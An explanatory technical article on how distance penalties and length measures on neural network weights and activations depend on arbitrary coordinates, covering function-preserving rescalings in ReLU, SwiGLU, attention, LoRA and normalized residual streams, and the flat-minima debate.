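# How Distance Penalties on Neural Network Activations and Weights Depend on Coordinates

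## What does it mean to measure the size of a change inside a network?

A distance penalty on a neural network is a number that grows as the network's weights or activations move away from a starting point. Engineers add such penalties during training to discourage unnecessary changes to a model, and researchers use similar numbers to limit how much they alter a model's activations while it runs. Both uses need a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. The result depends on which numbers are used to represent the network, because many different lists of numbers describe networks with identical outputs on every input.

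### Weights, activations and edits

A neural network computes its output from its input in stages, or layers. A very small network might have two inputs, two intermediate numbers and one output. A *hidden unit* computes each intermediate number by multiplying the inputs by fixed coefficients, adding the results and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two intermediate numbers.

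The coefficients are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The hidden values for a particular input form the *activation*, a vector (a list of numbers) that differs from input to input. The coefficients that turn the activation into the output are the *readout*. In larger networks, "readout" means the linear map (one that only multiplies by coefficients and adds the results) that any later part of the network applies to an activation.

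Current language models are mostly transformers, which keep a running vector, the *residual stream*, for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding (the vector representing the input token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The MLP block, one kind of layer, has the same form as the two-unit network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

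An *edit* is any deliberate change to the weights or to an activation. A weight edit affects every later input, while an activation edit lasts for one computation. Many methods limit or penalize the size of edits. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that pulling the weights toward their original values during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) delayed or prevented the loss of representations learned earlier. Weight decay, a related penalty on the weights' distance from zero rather than from their original values, sped up that loss in the same experiments. Steering adds a vector to an activation at a chosen strength, which practitioners tune ad hoc, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Latent adversarial training, which *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies to rephrased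 prompts, sets a threshold on edit length, and the consistency loss in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) is a distance between residual-stream activations.

### Norms, inner products and the matrix M

A *norm* assigns a length to every vector. The length is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. An *inner product* assigns a number to every pair of vectors u and v, and these numbers determine lengths and angles. It has the form u'Mv, where u' is u written as a row and the *metric* M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The squared length of an edit d is d'Md.

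With two coordinates and a diagonal M, the squared length is m₁d₁² + m₂d₂². The entries m₁ and m₂ determine how much movement in the first hidden unit counts as equal to a given movement in the second. Euclidean length sets both entries to 1, making M the identity matrix I, so a one-unit change counts the same in either coordinate. Nothing in the network's outputs justifies this equal treatment, because the scale of each hidden unit is partly arbitrary. Some norms, such as the largest absolute entry, don't come from any M, but most of the penalties listed above use the Euclidean norm, often called L2.

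In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) attribute much confusion to this habit. They argue that such calculations always involve a metric, but people assume it is the identity without saying so, drop it from the notation and then lose track of it when the coordinates change.

Other researchers choose M explicitly. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare directions in activation space using an inner product whose matrix they compute from the network's representations, because they argue that the Euclidean product misses part of the relevant geometry. For weights, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts a uniform Euclidean penalty on movement from a reference model with an older penalty that takes M from the Fisher metric, so that changes to important weights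 are penalized more.

### Two edits in two coordinate systems

Suppose the first hidden unit receives only the first input and the second unit receives only the second input, each with an incoming weight of 1, and the readout is (1, 1). The output is then ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). For the input (1, 2), the activation is (1, 2) and the output is 3.

Edit A adds (0.3, 0) to the activation and raises the output to 3.3. Edit B adds (0, 0.5) and raises it to 3.5. Their Euclidean lengths are 0.3 and 0.5, so A is the smaller edit.

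We can now multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and the second's by 0.1, and divide the readout weights by the same factors, which makes the readout (0.1, 10). Since ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α, the hidden values on the same input become 10 and 0.2, and the output is still 0.1 × 10 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The factors cancel for every input, so the two networks compute the same function. Rewriting weights and activations without changing any output is a *function-preserving change of coordinates*, which some papers call a gauge transformation.

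The edits have to follow the units they act on. A becomes (3, 0) and B becomes (0, 0.05).

| | Original coordinates | Rescaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Activation on input (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (10, 0.2) |
| Edit A | (0.3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Edit B | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.05) |
| Change in output from A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Change in output from B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length of A | 0.3 | 3 |
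| Euclidean length of B | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Both edits have the same effects as before, but A is now 60 times as long as B. A rule that permits edits up to length 0.4 would permit only A in the original network and only B in the rescaled one.

The factors 10 and 0.1 keep the arithmetic simple, but much milder factors also reverse the order. With factors a and b, the lengths are 0.3a and 0.5b, so A is the longer edit whenever a/b exceeds 5/3. For example, multiplying the first unit by 1.3 and dividing the second by 1.3 gives a ratio of 1.69, which is just enough.

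Measuring the edit relative to the activation does not prevent the reversal either. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because a fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. This removes the effect of multiplying a whole layer by a single number. In the example, however, the relative sizes of A and B go from about 0.13 and 0.22 to 0.30 and 0.005, so their order still reverses.

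Cain (2026) gives the general rule in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. If an invertible matrix D turns each activation h into Dh, and the readout W becomes WD⁻¹, the output stays the same. Euclidean length in the new coordinates then equals length under the metric G = D'D in the old ones. For the two-unit network, G has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. Rewriting the network and keeping M as the identity therefore gives the same lengths as leaving the network alone and changing M to G.

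Cain tried this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The class scores moved by at most about 0.000015 and no prediction changed, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations (the cosine of the angle between them) shifted by 0.13 on average. In a small image classifier, a stronger stretch changed the nearest neighbour of more than a third of the activations.

A changed order can also affect what people do to a model. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer's text. Two of a head's weight matrices, the query and key projections, affect the output only through their product, so multiplying the first by any positive number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged. As Kim puts it, "Only the units used to measure the head have changed". Kim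 chose which heads to delete by ranking them by the size of their gradients, which measure how sensitive the training loss is to each weight. Two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove, and the pruned models scored 50.92% and 94.84%.

Gradient size has the same weakness as edit length. Kim chose the rescalings deliberately, and that case was the largest of 14 such audits. The paired matrices in the study's eight public models were already close to balance, with correction factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so ordinary training may leave only a mild imbalance. However, some compression tools routinely rescale weights in this way.

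### Invariant, equivariant, orbit

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) defines two terms that apply to the example. A number is *invariant* under a set of coordinate changes if none of them changes its value. The output change from edit A is invariant, and is 0.3 in both columns of the table. An object is *equivariant* if it changes by a known rule that depends only on the coordinate change. The edit vector and the readout are both equivariant, because the coordinate change multiplies the edit vector's entries by 10 and 0.1 and the readout's entries by the inverse factors.

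When a rescaling multiplies coordinates by different factors, an edit's new Euclidean length depends on its direction, so it can't be computed from the old length alone. For example, the edits (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) both have length 0.3. If the rescaling multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, their lengths become 3 and 0.03.

The *orbit* of a network is the set of all weight settings reachable from it by the chosen coordinate changes. Here it contains every network with incoming weights a and b and readout (1/a, 1/b), for positive a and b. The sum of squared weights is 4 at the original member of this orbit and 200.02 at the rescaled one. Pal and Rai regard a quantity that varies like this along an orbit as a property of the chosen member, not as definite information about the learned function.

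The size of the orbit depends on the architecture and on which changes one allows. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that if the hidden layer had no ReLU, any invertible matrix and its inverse could replace the two factors. Transformers allow a mixture of such changes. Rotations preserve Euclidean length, so the problem comes from stretching.

A change keeps its length after the rescaling if the metric is transformed along with the coordinates. Under the transformation rule that Kristiadi and colleagues set out, the identity in the original network becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100 in the rescaled one. The squared length of A is then 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so its length is again 0.3, and the length of B is again 0.5. But applying the rule this way requires knowing which network started with the identity as its metric. A program that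 sums squares uses the identity on whatever network it receives, and someone who has only the rescaled network cannot tell from its outputs that the identity should have been applied to a different version. Some metrics, including the Fisher metric, avoid this problem because they are computed from the model's output probabilities.

### Coordinate dependence and usefulness

A measure of edit size can be independent of coordinates and still fail to measure what its user cares about. For example, a rule that gives every nonzero edit a size of 1 is invariant, but it is useless for almost any purpose.

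The absolute change in the output is a more serious candidate. It is invariant, and it ranks A below B in both versions of the network. It also gives the edit (1, −1) in the original coordinates a size of zero, because the edit's two components cancel at the readout. Zero is acceptable if only that output matters. But if another part of the network applies the readout (1, −1) to the same activation, the edit shifts that readout's value by 2, and the measure doesn't include this change.

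Euclidean length has the opposite problem: the edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, but the first changes the output by 2 and the second doesn't change it. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves more generally that edits can have the same length and move equally far along a reference direction, yet affect a linear readout differently. This proof shows only that the mismatch can happen. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) roughly estimates that, in language models, 86 to 94 per cent of a random change to an activation falls in directions that have no first-order effect on the output. A random edit as long as a steering vector may therefore have little effect on the steered trait.

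In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure in small ReLU networks trained on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They compared networks by the pattern of similarities among their activations. This pattern depends on coordinates, since it could be nearly uncorrelated between networks that computed exactly the same function. It is also a poor guide to what a network computes, because it could be highly correlated between networks that computed different functions.

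A measure that depends on coordinates can still be useful. An engineer working with a single network whose coordinates are sure to stay fixed may find by experiment that edits with a Euclidean norm below 0.4 are safe. The experiment supports that threshold only in those coordinates, so the engineer would have to test it again after any rescaling.

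## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's function unchanged?

An activation's coordinates can change without affecting the network's function if the weights before it can apply the change and every later computation that uses it can undo the change. If both steps are linear, any invertible matrix D works, but a nonlinear function between them usually limits which matrices work. Transformers have nonlinear functions only at some points, so the allowed changes differ between activations in the same model.

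### Hidden units

The rescaling of the two-unit network also leaves the function of any ReLU block W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ unchanged. For a diagonal matrix S with positive entries, it replaces W₁ with SW₁, b₁ with Sb₁ and W₂ with W₂S⁻¹. Reordering the units also leaves the function unchanged, for any σ that acts on each unit separately. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, include reordering in a catalogue of exact rewritings, which they use to align separately trained models before averaging their weights. Reordering changes how the units are numbered but not the Euclidean length of any activation.

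Mixing ReLU units generally changes the network's function. If two units receive 1 and −1, the ReLU of their sum is 0, but the sum of their ReLUs is 1. With smooth activations such as GELU, rescaling a unit also changes the function, because GELU(2z) is not 2GELU(z). The hidden units in a GELU block can generally only be reordered, which preserves Euclidean lengths, so those lengths don't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale as they do with ReLU.

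Many current language models use a gated block called SwiGLU instead. It computes W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a smooth function. The gate has to stay as it is, but W_up enters linearly. As Kim notes, one can therefore multiply row j of W_up by any nonzero number c, including a negative one, and divide column j of W_down by c without changing the function. Each channel can have its own c. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which presents a method for storing models in fewer bits, shows that W_down can undo a rotation of the channels but that the weights before W_down can't fully apply the rotation.

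### Attention heads

To compare two positions in a text, an attention head computes a *query* W_Q x from the vector x at one position and a *key* W_K y from the vector y at the other. Their inner product, x'W_Q'W_K y, is the attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the *values* W_V y from all positions, and W_O maps the average back to the residual stream.

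Only the product W_Q'W_K affects the scores, so replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λ')⁻¹W_K leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix Λ. The reciprocal scaling that Kim used to change pruning decisions is the special case in which Λ multiplies everything by one number. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), so the score is 5. With Λ = diag(10, 0.1), the query becomes (10, 0.2) and the key becomes (0.3, 10). The score is still 3 + 2 = 5, but the key's length has increased from 3.2 to 10.0.

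One can change the coordinates of the values separately in the same way. For any invertible S, replacing W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged, because averaging whole vectors is linear. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, provided that all four matrices of each head move together.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, report a theorem that this list is complete for a single attention layer. Two layers that compute the same function differ only by the changes above, provided that their matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions.

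*Rotary position embedding* (RoPE), a common design choice, reduces the freedom to change query and key coordinates. It marks positions by rotating pairs of these coordinates, each pair at its own speed. The score becomes x'W_Q'R(τ)W_K y, where R(τ) is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the positions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive which changes still leave the score unchanged. If Λ acts on the queries and Λ₂ on the keys, then Λ'R(τ)Λ₂ must equal R(τ) for every τ. Setting τ to 0 gives Λ₂ = (Λ')⁻¹, as before. Substituting this back shows that Λ must commute with every R(τ), meaning ΛR(τ) = R(τ)Λ. When all the speeds differ, the only matrices that commute with every R(τ) rotate each coordinate pair by its own angle and scale it by its own factor.

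When a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, a head of dimension d has d adjustable numbers for them instead of d². Tran and colleagues reach the same result, and *GaugeQuant* counts half as many because it considers rotations without stretching. Older models instead add a position vector to the input, and Tran and colleagues show that this leaves all d² numbers adjustable.

*Grouped-query attention* saves memory by having several query heads share one key head and one value head, so all the query heads in a group must use the same Λ. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the combined count for RoPE and grouped-query attention. For example, in a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128, changes of coordinates for the queries and keys have 32 × 128² = 524,288 free parameters. RoPE reduces this to 32 × 128 = 4,096, and sharing eight key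 heads reduces it further to 8 × 128 = 1,024. RoPE doesn't affect the values, so their count falls only from 524,288 to 8 × 128² = 131,072, and they account for most of the remaining freedom.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters. It keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains an update BA to add to it, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is small. Kim points out that replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix G, leaves the update unchanged.

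In the smallest case, with B = 2 and A = 3, the update is 6 and the squared entries of the factors add up to 13. Setting G to 10 gives B = 20 and A = 0.3. The update is still 6, but the sum of squares is now 400.09. Penalizing BA instead of the factors removes this dependence on G. The r components of an adapter are equally arbitrary. Kim proves that, with a suitable G, deleting one of them can change the update by an amount with no upper limit.

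### The residual stream

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so both must use the same coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimization methods, notes that the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix must therefore share one rotation. The residual stream's coordinates can't be changed separately for each layer, as those of hidden units or attention heads can.

Normalization restricts the choice further. In a *pre-norm* transformer, the usual current design, each layer normalizes a copy of the stream before using it, so the stream goes from h to h + F(N(h)). The most common normalization in recent open models is RMSNorm:

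N(h) = h / √(m + ε)

Here m is the mean of the squared entries of h, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned *gain* then multiplies each entry, but the next weight matrix can absorb it.

A rotation U (here including reflections) leaves m the same, so N(Uh) = UN(h). If each matrix W that reads the normalized stream is replaced by WU', and each matrix W that writes to the stream by UW, the computation inside the layers stays the same. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this derivation and credits it to earlier work on SliceGPT, a compression method.

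A uniform rescaling is also possible. Multiply the embeddings, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, by a positive number g, and leave the reading matrices alone. The stream starts as gh instead of h. If ε is zero, N(gh) = N(h), because g multiplies both the vector and the root of its mean square. The layer therefore receives the same input as before, and its rescaled writing weights produce gF(N(h)). The stream becomes

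gh + gF(N(h)) = g(h + F(N(h)))

The factor g passes through every layer in this way, and the final normalization removes it before the output matrix. Li and Shen combine g and U into a single change of coordinates, gU.

If ε is nonzero, rescaling the stream by g preserves the network's function only approximately, unless one also multiplies ε by g². The error is usually small. For example, with a mean square of 1 and an ε of one millionth, doubling the stream changes the normalized vector by less than one part in a million.

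An edit d to the stream becomes gUd, so its Euclidean length changes by the factor g. Activation lengths change by the same factor, so relative lengths don't depend on the coordinates. If g = 3, an edit of length 5 on an activation of length 100 becomes an edit of length 15 on an activation of length 300, which is still 5 per cent. Steering strengths expressed as a fraction of the activation's length are therefore invariant here, although they weren't in the ReLU example. The order of two edits by length is also invariant, and so is the factor by which the stream's length grows from one layer to another, since all layers share the same g.

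No other linear change of the whole stream works with RMSNorm. For the reading weights to undo a change D, some fixed matrix B must satisfy N(Dh) = BN(h) for every h. Normalization keeps the direction of its input, so Dh and Bh always point the same way. Two invertible linear maps do this for every vector only if one is a constant multiple of the other. The equation then implies that the length of Dh is always the same multiple of the length of h, so D is a rotation times a uniform scale.

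Stretching one coordinate can change the function of a network that divides activations by their length. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns (3, 4) into (30, 4) and (4, 3) into (40, 3). If we divide each result by its length and then undo the stretch, we recover the original directions, but with lengths of 0.165 and 0.125 instead of 1. The factor needed to restore a length of 1 depends on the input, so fixed weights can't supply it for every input.

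If the gains are not moved into the next matrix, most rotations change the network's function. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates then leave it unchanged, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer. No two did in the five public models that Sweeney checked. Reorderings and sign flips still matter when copying an edit between versions of a model. Sweeney trained a sentiment adapter with 94.5 per cent accuracy and moved it to a reordered, sign-flipped copy of its model. Its accuracy was 94.4 per cent when the move accounted for both changes, but 52.3 per cent when it ignored the sign flips.

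LayerNorm, the older alternative, subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. So Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, allows any rotation for RMSNorm models but only rotations that keep this mean direction fixed for LayerNorm models. Sweeney notes that flipping the sign of the whole stream also works. Sweeney's tests support this. Permitted changes in seven models moved the output scores by at most 0.00013, while flipping the signs of entries separately in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by 105.8.

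Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm removes the restriction on rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes LayerNorm as a subtraction of the mean followed by RMSNorm, and neighboring weights can absorb the subtraction. The resulting RMSNorm model has the same outputs and allows any rotation. LayerNorm therefore limits the rotations only if the rewritten network must keep LayerNorm.

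With LayerNorm, the weights that write to the residual stream can also stretch the mean direction, along which all entries are equal, by any factor. This change isn't a rotation, but it doesn't affect the output because every layer subtracts the mean before using the stream. For the same reason, an edit that adds the same number to every entry has no effect, however large the number. Relative lengths in these models are reliable only after subtracting the mean from both the edit and the activation.

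### Every invertible map, or only some?

Others describe a much larger freedom. Cain, the source of the general rule in the previous section, states that representations have meaning only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) describes an "exact GL(d) gauge freedom" in activations, where GL(d) is the set of all invertible d × d matrices. Karasan, like Yao and colleagues, instead limits the freedom to changes that the architecture can absorb. These statements seem to conflict for the residual stream, since a general invertible matrix is not a rotation times a scale.

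The two sides make different assumptions about the network. Cain's proposition assumes that the next step is linear, and the experiments apply D to hidden activations that the network has already computed. The classifier's weights absorb D⁻¹, but D itself is an extra matrix in front of them. Picozzi's supplementary proof is more general. It splits a network into a first part h and a second part g, and replaces them with Dh and gD⁻¹. The combined function stays the same for any network because D⁻¹ cancels D. In a transformer's residual stream, however, this requires multiplying by D⁻¹ before each normalization. The standard architecture doesn't include that matrix, and the argument above shows that its existing weights can't have the same effect.

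Both claims are therefore correct. Cain and Picozzi are right that a model's behavior alone doesn't determine distances in its residual stream. Someone could build a program with identical outputs that stores the stream in stretched coordinates, and Euclidean length would rank edits differently there. But within a given RMSNorm architecture, no change of coordinates that the weights can absorb will alter how Euclidean length ranks a pair of edits in the residual stream. The example of edits A and B, whose ranking reversed when the hidden units were rescaled, does not carry over to the residual stream of such a model.

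Cain's paper allows for this, saying that residual pathways and normalization may add structure that its small networks lack. The narrower result covers only linear changes that work for every possible stream vector. It shows that relative Euclidean length is well defined under those changes, but not that this length is a good guide to what an edit does.

### The architectural floor

Yao and colleagues derive a minimum requirement from the architecture's symmetries, which are all the invertible transformations of the weights that leave the function unchanged for every weight setting and every input. At a *reading point*, the place in the network where someone records an activation, each symmetry may change the activation in a definite way. A claim about the model's function must hold under all these changes. This requirement is the architectural floor, so researchers may treat more versions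 of an activation as equivalent, as Cain and Picozzi do, but not fewer.

The floor is much higher at queries and keys than in the residual stream. Yao and colleagues prove in one line that no fixed inner product can meet it there. Suppose b(u, v) is an inner product that stays the same under every invertible matrix. One such matrix multiplies every vector by a number c, so

b(u, v) = b(cu, cv) = c²b(u, v)

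for every positive c. With c = 2, b(u, v) equals four times itself and must be zero. Since u and v were arbitrary, b is zero everywhere and measures nothing.

The paper handles RoPE with a separate argument, but the short proof also works there because RoPE still permits multiplying all queries by c and all keys by 1/c. The separate argument also shows that angles can change, since each coordinate pair can be scaled by its own factor. The short proof applies to the residual stream too, with the uniform scale g as c. But there, every rewriting multiplies all inner products by the same g², so their ratios don't change.

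The proof rules out using the same matrix M for every version of the model, but it doesn't rule out a metric recomputed from each version's own weights or activations.

| Activation | Changes that the weights can absorb | Euclidean quantities that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotations, one common scale | Angles, ratios of lengths |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | The same for the mean-free part, any stretch of the mean direction | Angles and ratios after subtracting the mean |
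| GELU hidden units | Reordering | Lengths and angles |
| ReLU hidden units | Reordering, a positive factor per unit | None in general |
| SwiGLU channels before W_down | Reordering, a nonzero factor per channel | None in general |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix per head | None |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a scale per coordinate pair | Angles and ratios within one pair |
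| Values | Any invertible matrix per value head | None |
| Vector between LoRA factors | Any invertible matrix | None |

Training produces a single set of weights, so one can object that lengths measured in those weights are facts about that model, even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree, but they say that such facts describe the weights and the training process together. A broader claim requires showing that the measurement is stable across training runs.

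### Rewritings in everyday use

Engineers already change the coordinates of working models, mostly to compress them. *Quantization* stores weights and activations with fewer bits, and a few large entries can force coarse rounding on all the others. Karasan describes two methods that rotate the residual stream. QuaRot inserts fixed rotations and merges them into the neighboring weights, while SpinQuant learns its rotations. Kim cites SmoothQuant, which moves scale from activations into the weight matrix that multiplies them. At full precision these changes leave the model's function the same, but the rounding that follows alters it slightly.

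QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the residual stream, which preserves every Euclidean length in it, so a limit on edit size there still allows the same edits as long as they are rotated with the stream. SmoothQuant typically rescales the normalized copy of the stream that a layer reads, by changing the gain on each channel and adjusting the next weight matrix to match. Each channel gets its own factor, as in the ReLU example, so this rescaling can change which of two edits to the normalized copy is larger, even though it leaves the stream itself unchanged.

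## Does the distance between two sets of weights mean anything?

The Euclidean distance between two sets of weights can be large when the networks compute the same function and small when their outputs differ greatly. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two weights, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. It returns its input unchanged at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1), although these settings are 9.04 apart. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.2) covers a distance of only 0.1 but doubles every output.

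More extreme weights can make the mismatch arbitrarily large. The weights (1000, 0.001) are about 999 away from (1, 1), but the network still returns its input. Raising b from 0.001 to 0.002 then doubles the output.

Distance is more informative when the weights are moderate in size. If no weight in either setting is larger than R in magnitude, a move of length d changes the product ab by at most √2 × R × d. With R = 10, a move of 0.1 can change the product by at most 1.41, and the move from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.2) changes it by 1. A short enough move between moderate weights therefore guarantees a similar function. But a long move may leave the function unchanged, because it may run along the orbit, which here is the curve ab = 1.

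### Flat and sharp minima

This problem became well known through a debate about *flatness*. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the loss, a measure of error on the training data. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. According to a hypothesis that goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they perform better on new data. But "a little" refers to a distance between weights, so flatness can depend on coordinates too.

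Suppose the two-weight network has a single training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have zero loss. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. At a minimum, the curvature is b² along a and a² along b, so the trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Yet the two networks compute the same function, so they perform identically on new data.

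Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that ReLU networks have the same problem. Scaling one layer up and another down can turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many curvatures at once.

Another measure takes the highest loss within a small ball around the minimum. Rescaling can shrink one layer's weights so much that the ball includes a network with constant output. In the example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (10, 0.1) includes (10, 0), where every output is zero. The loss rises to about 0.5 within this ball, but only to 0.011 within the same distance of (1, 1).

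Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region fails for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues showed that this volume is infinite at every minimum they considered. In the two-weight network, the pairs of weights whose product lies within δ of 1 form a strip of width 2δ/a at each positive a. The strip's area between a = 1 and a = A is 2δ ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

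These results don't refute the hypothesis that flat minima tend to generalize better. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They constructed their sharp minima by rescaling and did not show that training reaches them. They also found no similar problem with ReLU rescaling when sharpness is measured by searching for high loss only within a random subspace of the weights.

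The example also suggests that a low trace is more informative than a high one. A low trace means that the function has at least one flat version, but a high trace may come from the scaling alone. On the curve ab = 1, the trace a² + b² can be arbitrarily large but never falls below 2.

### Two repairs

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the curvature of each layer by the squared norm of that layer's weights. For either weight, a or b, this gives a²b², which is 1 at both settings. To test the measure, they trained a small image classifier 144 times with different initializations and batch sizes. The version of the measure that uses the trace had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization error. They then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25. Their measure stayed the same, but measures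 based on the Hessian alone now correlated only very weakly with the error.

This repair works when one positive number multiplies each whole layer, but not when each hidden unit has its own factor. Petzka and colleagues therefore add a version that also handles separate factors. Neither version covers the invertible matrices that can mix the coordinates inside an attention head.

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a metric, G, that people leave out of the notation, and they replace the Hessian H with G⁻¹H. Suppose someone describes the two-weight network by p = 10a and q = b/10 instead of a and b. The setting (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1), and the trace of the plain Hessian goes from 2 to 100.01. The metric also changes, from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100. Dividing each curvature by the matching metric entry and adding the results gives 0.01/0.01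 + 100/100 = 2, the original trace. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H also stay the same, whichever metric one starts with.

Their repair makes two descriptions of the same setting agree, but two different settings can still disagree when both are described in the variables a and b. In those variables the metric is the identity at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the traces are still 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave symmetries within one set of variables to future work.

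In *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023) also object that Dinh and colleagues compared flatness within a single, arbitrary reference space. They propose the scalar curvature, which at a minimum equals tr(H)² − tr(H²), and say that it should change when the variables do. For the two-weight network, the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue at every minimum, so the scalar curvature is zero at all of them and cannot distinguish between them.

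### Flatness in transformers

More recent work tries to remove the symmetry by treating each orbit as a single point in a new space, called a *quotient*. For the two-weight network, a point in the quotient is a value of the product ab. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that the head-by-head symmetries of a GELU transformer give a smooth quotient, except at special weight settings.

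*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains why measuring flatness requires this step. The loss is constant along an orbit, so the Hessian has zero curvature in those directions even if every change to the function raises the loss. At (10, 0.1), the flat direction is (10, −0.1), which increases a and decreases b by the same proportion. This direction is flat because the model uses two weights when one could represent the same functions.

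da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, apply the idea to attention. They start from *adaptive sharpness*, an existing measure that limits each weight's change relative to its size. In the two-weight network, raising both weights by 10% takes the product from 1 to 1.21 at either setting, so the measure is invariant there. In an attention head, however, an invertible matrix can replace each weight with a mixture of several. An entry that is zero in one version can be large in another, so its relative change depends on the version.

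Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, accounts for the full symmetry of attention when measuring the size of a change, and follows the shortest paths in the quotient instead of straight lines through the weights. Approximating these paths to first order gives the existing adaptive measures. When da Silva and colleagues included higher-order terms, they found that geodesic sharpness correlated strongly with generalization in both image and language transformers, where earlier measures had shown little or no correlation. This supports their suspicion that the symmetries had hidden a real relationship, though it doesn't show that flatness causes good generalization.

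Taking a measure's lowest value over the orbit is a simpler way to make it invariant. In the two-weight example, the lowest value of the trace is 2. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) applies this method to classifiers, where adding the same vector to every class's readout changes a flatness measure but not the predicted probabilities. The paper concedes that large shifts of this kind may be rare in ordinary training, but argues that their rarity does not justify a guarantee that changes while the function stays the same.

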